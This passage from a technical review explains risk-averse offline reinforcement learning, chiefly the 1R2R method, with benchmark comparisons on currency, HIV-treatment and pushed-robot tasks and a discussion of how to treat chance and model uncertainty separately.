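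The penalty for both kinds of uncertainty together is smaller than the sum of their separate penalties. With K = 1 and α = 0.2, a σ_E of 4 gives a penalty of 5.6 if there is no other noise. If σ_A is 3, the penalty is already 4.2, and adding a σ_E of 4 raises it by only 2.8, to 7.0. So 1R2R avoids unfamiliar actions less strongly in noisy parts of a task.

In a deterministic task, the only uncertainty comes from not knowing the dynamics exactly. On standard robot datasets without noise, 1R2R achieved about the same average return as the strongest risk-neutral methods. Without the risk-averse sampling, training often diverged or gave worse policies. Caution can therefore help even when the environment has no randomness, because it guards against errors in the model.

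### Currency exchange and HIV treatment

In one test with random transitions, the agent must convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline while the exchange rate drifts at random. Waiting for a better rate pays off on average but sometimes ends badly. In another test, the agent sets the doses of two HIV drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days, and the drugs' effectiveness varies at random.

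The table compares 1R2R with CODAC and RAMBO. CODAC learns a distribution of returns and lowers its estimates for actions outside the log. RAMBO, an earlier method by Rigter and colleagues, also trains inside a pessimistic model, but its pessimism guards only against gaps in the log, and it is risk-neutral toward random outcomes. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

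| Method | Currency: CVaR, worst 10% | Currency: mean | HIV: CVaR, worst 10% | HIV: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk-averse sampling | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

The currency task is the clearest evidence that 1R2R responds to random transitions. Its risk-averse sampling doubles the CVaR and lowers the average return by 21 points. A single network does nearly as well as the ensemble, so most of the gain must come from caution about random transitions rather than about model error. CODAC, which doesn't learn a model, has a slightly higher CVaR and a lower average return, so a model isn't necessary to reach this CVaR.

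The HIV task provides weaker evidence about how well 1R2R handles random outcomes. 1R2R scores far higher than CODAC, but RAMBO, which has no aversion to random outcomes, comes within 1.4 points of 1R2R. 1R2R without risk-averse sampling scores much lower, partly because some of its training runs were unstable. On this task, the main benefit of 1R2R may be protection against errors in the learned model.

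### Robots under random pushes

Rigter and colleagues also added random forces to two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2D, at two strengths each. Unlike noisy rewards, a push changes where the robot ends up and can make it fall. They collected three kinds of logs. The "medium" logs come from a policy about 40% as good as an expert, "medium-replay" contains everything recorded while training that policy, and "medium-expert" mixes logs from the medium policy and an expert.

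The table lists CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes, averaged over the two robots and two strengths. CQL, TD3+BC and IQL are risk-neutral methods that learn without a model. CQL biases its value estimates downward, while TD3+BC and IQL keep the policy close to the logged behavior.

| Log | 1R2R | CODAC | RAMBO | CQL | TD3+BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 31.2 | 32.4 | 25.5 | 36.8 | 35.5 | 27.1 |
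| Medium-replay | 42.9 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 1.7 |
| Medium-expert | 36.6 | 36.5 | 25.6 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 40.0 |

1R2R is clearly best on the medium-replay logs. On the medium logs, it comes close to the top score on three of the four tasks, but it is behind three other methods on average because it does poorly on Walker2D with strong pushes, scoring 19.4 against 48.2 for TD3+BC. Rigter and colleagues nevertheless describe it as the best method on the medium logs too.

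On the mixed medium-expert logs, CQL and TD3+BC beat 1R2R by more than 20 points, even though neither tries to avoid risk. 1R2R also trailed when transitions were deterministic. On the deterministic Hopper with a medium-expert log, it averaged 81.6, while the best risk-neutral method averaged 111.9. Rigter and colleagues point out that earlier work had also found model-based methods weaker on mixed data.

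IQL's results show how misleading deterministic benchmarks can be. On the deterministic medium-replay log for Hopper, it averaged 94.7. With moderate pushes, it averaged −0.5, so it failed in typical episodes as well as bad ones. Its CVaR was also near zero on the currency and HIV tasks. But on the medium-expert log for Hopper with moderate pushes, IQL had the highest CVaR of all the methods, at 75.0.

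All these comparisons depend on well-chosen settings. Rigter and colleagues picked α and the length of the simulated runs separately for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which a user who has only logged data can't do. They tuned most of the competing methods in the same way.

### Should one penalty cover both?

Merging chance and ignorance is simple, but the two can call for different responses. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 0 or 10, decided by a fair coin flip on each play. Another arm always gives the same reward, but the agent doesn't know whether it is 0 or 10 and considers both equally likely. For a single play, the two arms have the same reward distribution, so 1R2R would treat them alike.

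Over 100 plays, the coin arm yields a total close to 500. The unknown arm yields either 0 or 1,000, but a single trial would show which. The table shows each arm's value when CVaR over the worst half is applied to both uncertainties together, or to only one, with an ordinary average over the other.

| Caution about | Coin arm | Unknown arm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance and ignorance together | 0 | 0 |
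| Chance only | 0 | 5 |
| Ignorance only | 5 | 0 |

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, are cautious about ignorance only. They compute the average return under each candidate model μ and then apply the entropic value across models:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[G\mid\mu]}\Big]$$

At β = −0.5, the coin arm is worth 5 and the unknown arm 1.4. The researchers argue that this suits problems such as autonomous driving, where the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. However, their experiments don't show a clear benefit. In a grid world, the cautious agent behaved almost like the neutral one. In an option-pricing task, β = −0.001 made the agent overly cautious, while −0.01 and −0.1 left it close to neutral. The formula implies the reverse order, so training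 noise may have affected the results more than β did.

Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that an agent should be able to learn a different response to each kind of uncertainty. They give the agent an ensemble whose members tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations. The agent can then learn how to act when the members disagree, for example by choosing a safe default. 1R2R also uses disagreement, but only adds it to the spread of outcomes, so its policy can't respond to disagreement separately.

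Another option is to let the agent keep learning, whereas 1R2R's uncertainty about the transition probabilities stays fixed after training. Rigter's thesis includes a method that adds the agent's current beliefs about the environment to the state and maximises the CVaR of the whole return. The agent can then plan to gather information, for example by trying the unknown arm once. This method applies only to small problems.

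### Separate measures for chance and ignorance

A recent approach gives the designer a separate control for each kind of uncertainty. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply an inner risk measure to the random next state under each candidate model and an outer one across the models. With the signs set for rewards, their Bellman equation is

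$$V(s)=\max_a\;\rho_{\text{outer}}\Big(\rho_{\text{inner}}\big(r+\gamma V(s')\;\big|\;s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\;\Big|\;p\sim\text{beliefs}\Big)$$

The motivating example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the income distribution. Merging the uncertainties gives the average income of the lowest 5% in a blend of all plausible distributions. Keeping them separate gives the average income of the poorest 5% in the worse half of the plausible distributions, which matches the policymaker's aim more closely.

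The algorithm repeatedly acts, updates its posterior distribution over transition probabilities, and replans. To evaluate an action, it samples many candidate sets of transition probabilities from the posterior, scores the action under each with the inner risk measure, and combines the scores with the outer risk measure. As data accumulate, the candidates converge on the true probabilities and the outer measure stops affecting the combined score, while the inner measure continues to penalise randomness in the transitions.

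In one test, a player sees how many of ten coins landed heads and can bet on whether the next total will be higher or lower. Each coin lands heads 60% of the time. A risk-neutral player bets at every total except 6. A player who uses CVaR over the worst half of outcomes as the inner measure also declines to bet at 5 and 7, where the odds are favorable but a bet would still lose more than a third of the time.

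To test the outer measure, Han and colleagues trained agents on these coins and then changed the coins' bias. Agents with CVaR over the worst 60% as the outer measure had lower worst-case losses than agents with an ordinary outer average. In the original environment, both learned the same policy, so the protection didn't reduce long-run performance.

Tests on real prices gave the opposite result. The agents hedged options on two Chinese stock indices over one year, with an ordinary average as the inner measure. They lost 401 and 190 yuan with CVaR as the outer measure, but only 96 and 99 with an ordinary average. Both did better than a standard hedging formula, which lost 455 and 253. Each result comes from a single price history, so it is weak evidence about which agent would do better in bad years. But the results show that caution about the model can increase losses when the feared errors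 don't occur.

Zhang and Ornik (2026), in *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations*, instead derive transition probabilities from uncertainty about the dynamics. Their robot has to cross regions where it can't measure its position, and its response to commands isn't known exactly. The planner takes all the dynamics consistent with earlier measurements and estimates the share of them that would make the robot leave a region by each side. It uses these shares as probabilities and minimises the expected cost, with an extra penalty λ for leaving by the wrong side.

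In a simulated flight with λ = 1, the robot went through the unobserved region and took about 361 seconds. With λ = 300, it went around and took about 411 seconds. All the caution comes from λ, since the planner otherwise minimises an average. The conversion treats a fixed unknown as a new random draw at every crossing. If the robot's response to commands is consistently off, it will probably miss in the same direction each time, and the planner's probabilities don't include that correlation.

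### Caution at every step, scores for whole episodes

1R2R reweights the possible outcomes of every simulated step, so it trains for nested CVaR, but Rigter and colleagues evaluate it by static CVaR. They acknowledge the mismatch and say it is unclear how to evaluate an agent by nested risk. Training directly for static CVaR would probably require reweighting whole simulated episodes, and model errors grow as simulations get longer.

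In the 50-step HIV task, 1R2R used α = 0.7. Applying that setting at every step can multiply the probability of an unlucky episode by up to (1/0.7)^50, or about 56 million, while static CVaR over the worst 10% can multiply it by at most 10. The actual effect is smaller, especially for actions that are common in the log, because half of each training batch comes unaltered from the log.

The α used in training therefore has no fixed relation to the 10% used for scoring. In the twelve tests with pushed robots, the best training value was 0.9 in six cases, 0.7 in four and 0.5 in two. Tuning α amounts to trying a few nested objectives to find one whose policy also has a good static CVaR.

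Rigter and colleagues argue that an agent should be cautious at every step about what it doesn't know, because it should never leave the area that the log covers. The example of ten payments of +1 or −1 partly supports this argument. Nested CVaR scores the payments at −10, which is far too harsh if they are independent coin flips, but right if they all depend on one unknown that stays the same for the whole episode.

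### Errors that the ensemble can't detect

Both rsVAC and 1R2R predict Gaussian next states, which Rigter and colleagues list as a limitation. A single Gaussian can't represent the two separate outcomes for the car that slides left or right on the icy road. Every network in an ensemble would make roughly the same mistake, so the ensemble would show little epistemic uncertainty. Drawing more candidates wouldn't help, because they would come from the same wrong distribution.

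The results on Walker2D are consistent with this. Keeping 15 networks instead of 5, or drawing 50 candidates instead of 10, mostly gave similar or worse scores. Training only on simulated data lowered scores much more. With strong pushes and the medium-replay log, CVaR over the worst 10% fell from 46.0 to 1.8. Rigter and colleagues suggest that the logged data normally compensate for errors in the model.

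The pushes may be hard to model because the force drifts gradually, so a strong push to the right usually precedes another. Unless the state includes the current force, a model that draws independent noise at each step would miss this correlation and underestimate how long a run of strong pushes in one direction can last.

Bending can also only raise the probability of bad outcomes that the model already predicts. If an accident is too rare to appear in the log, the networks could all predict that the action is safe, so even the worst of their ten candidate states would be safe.
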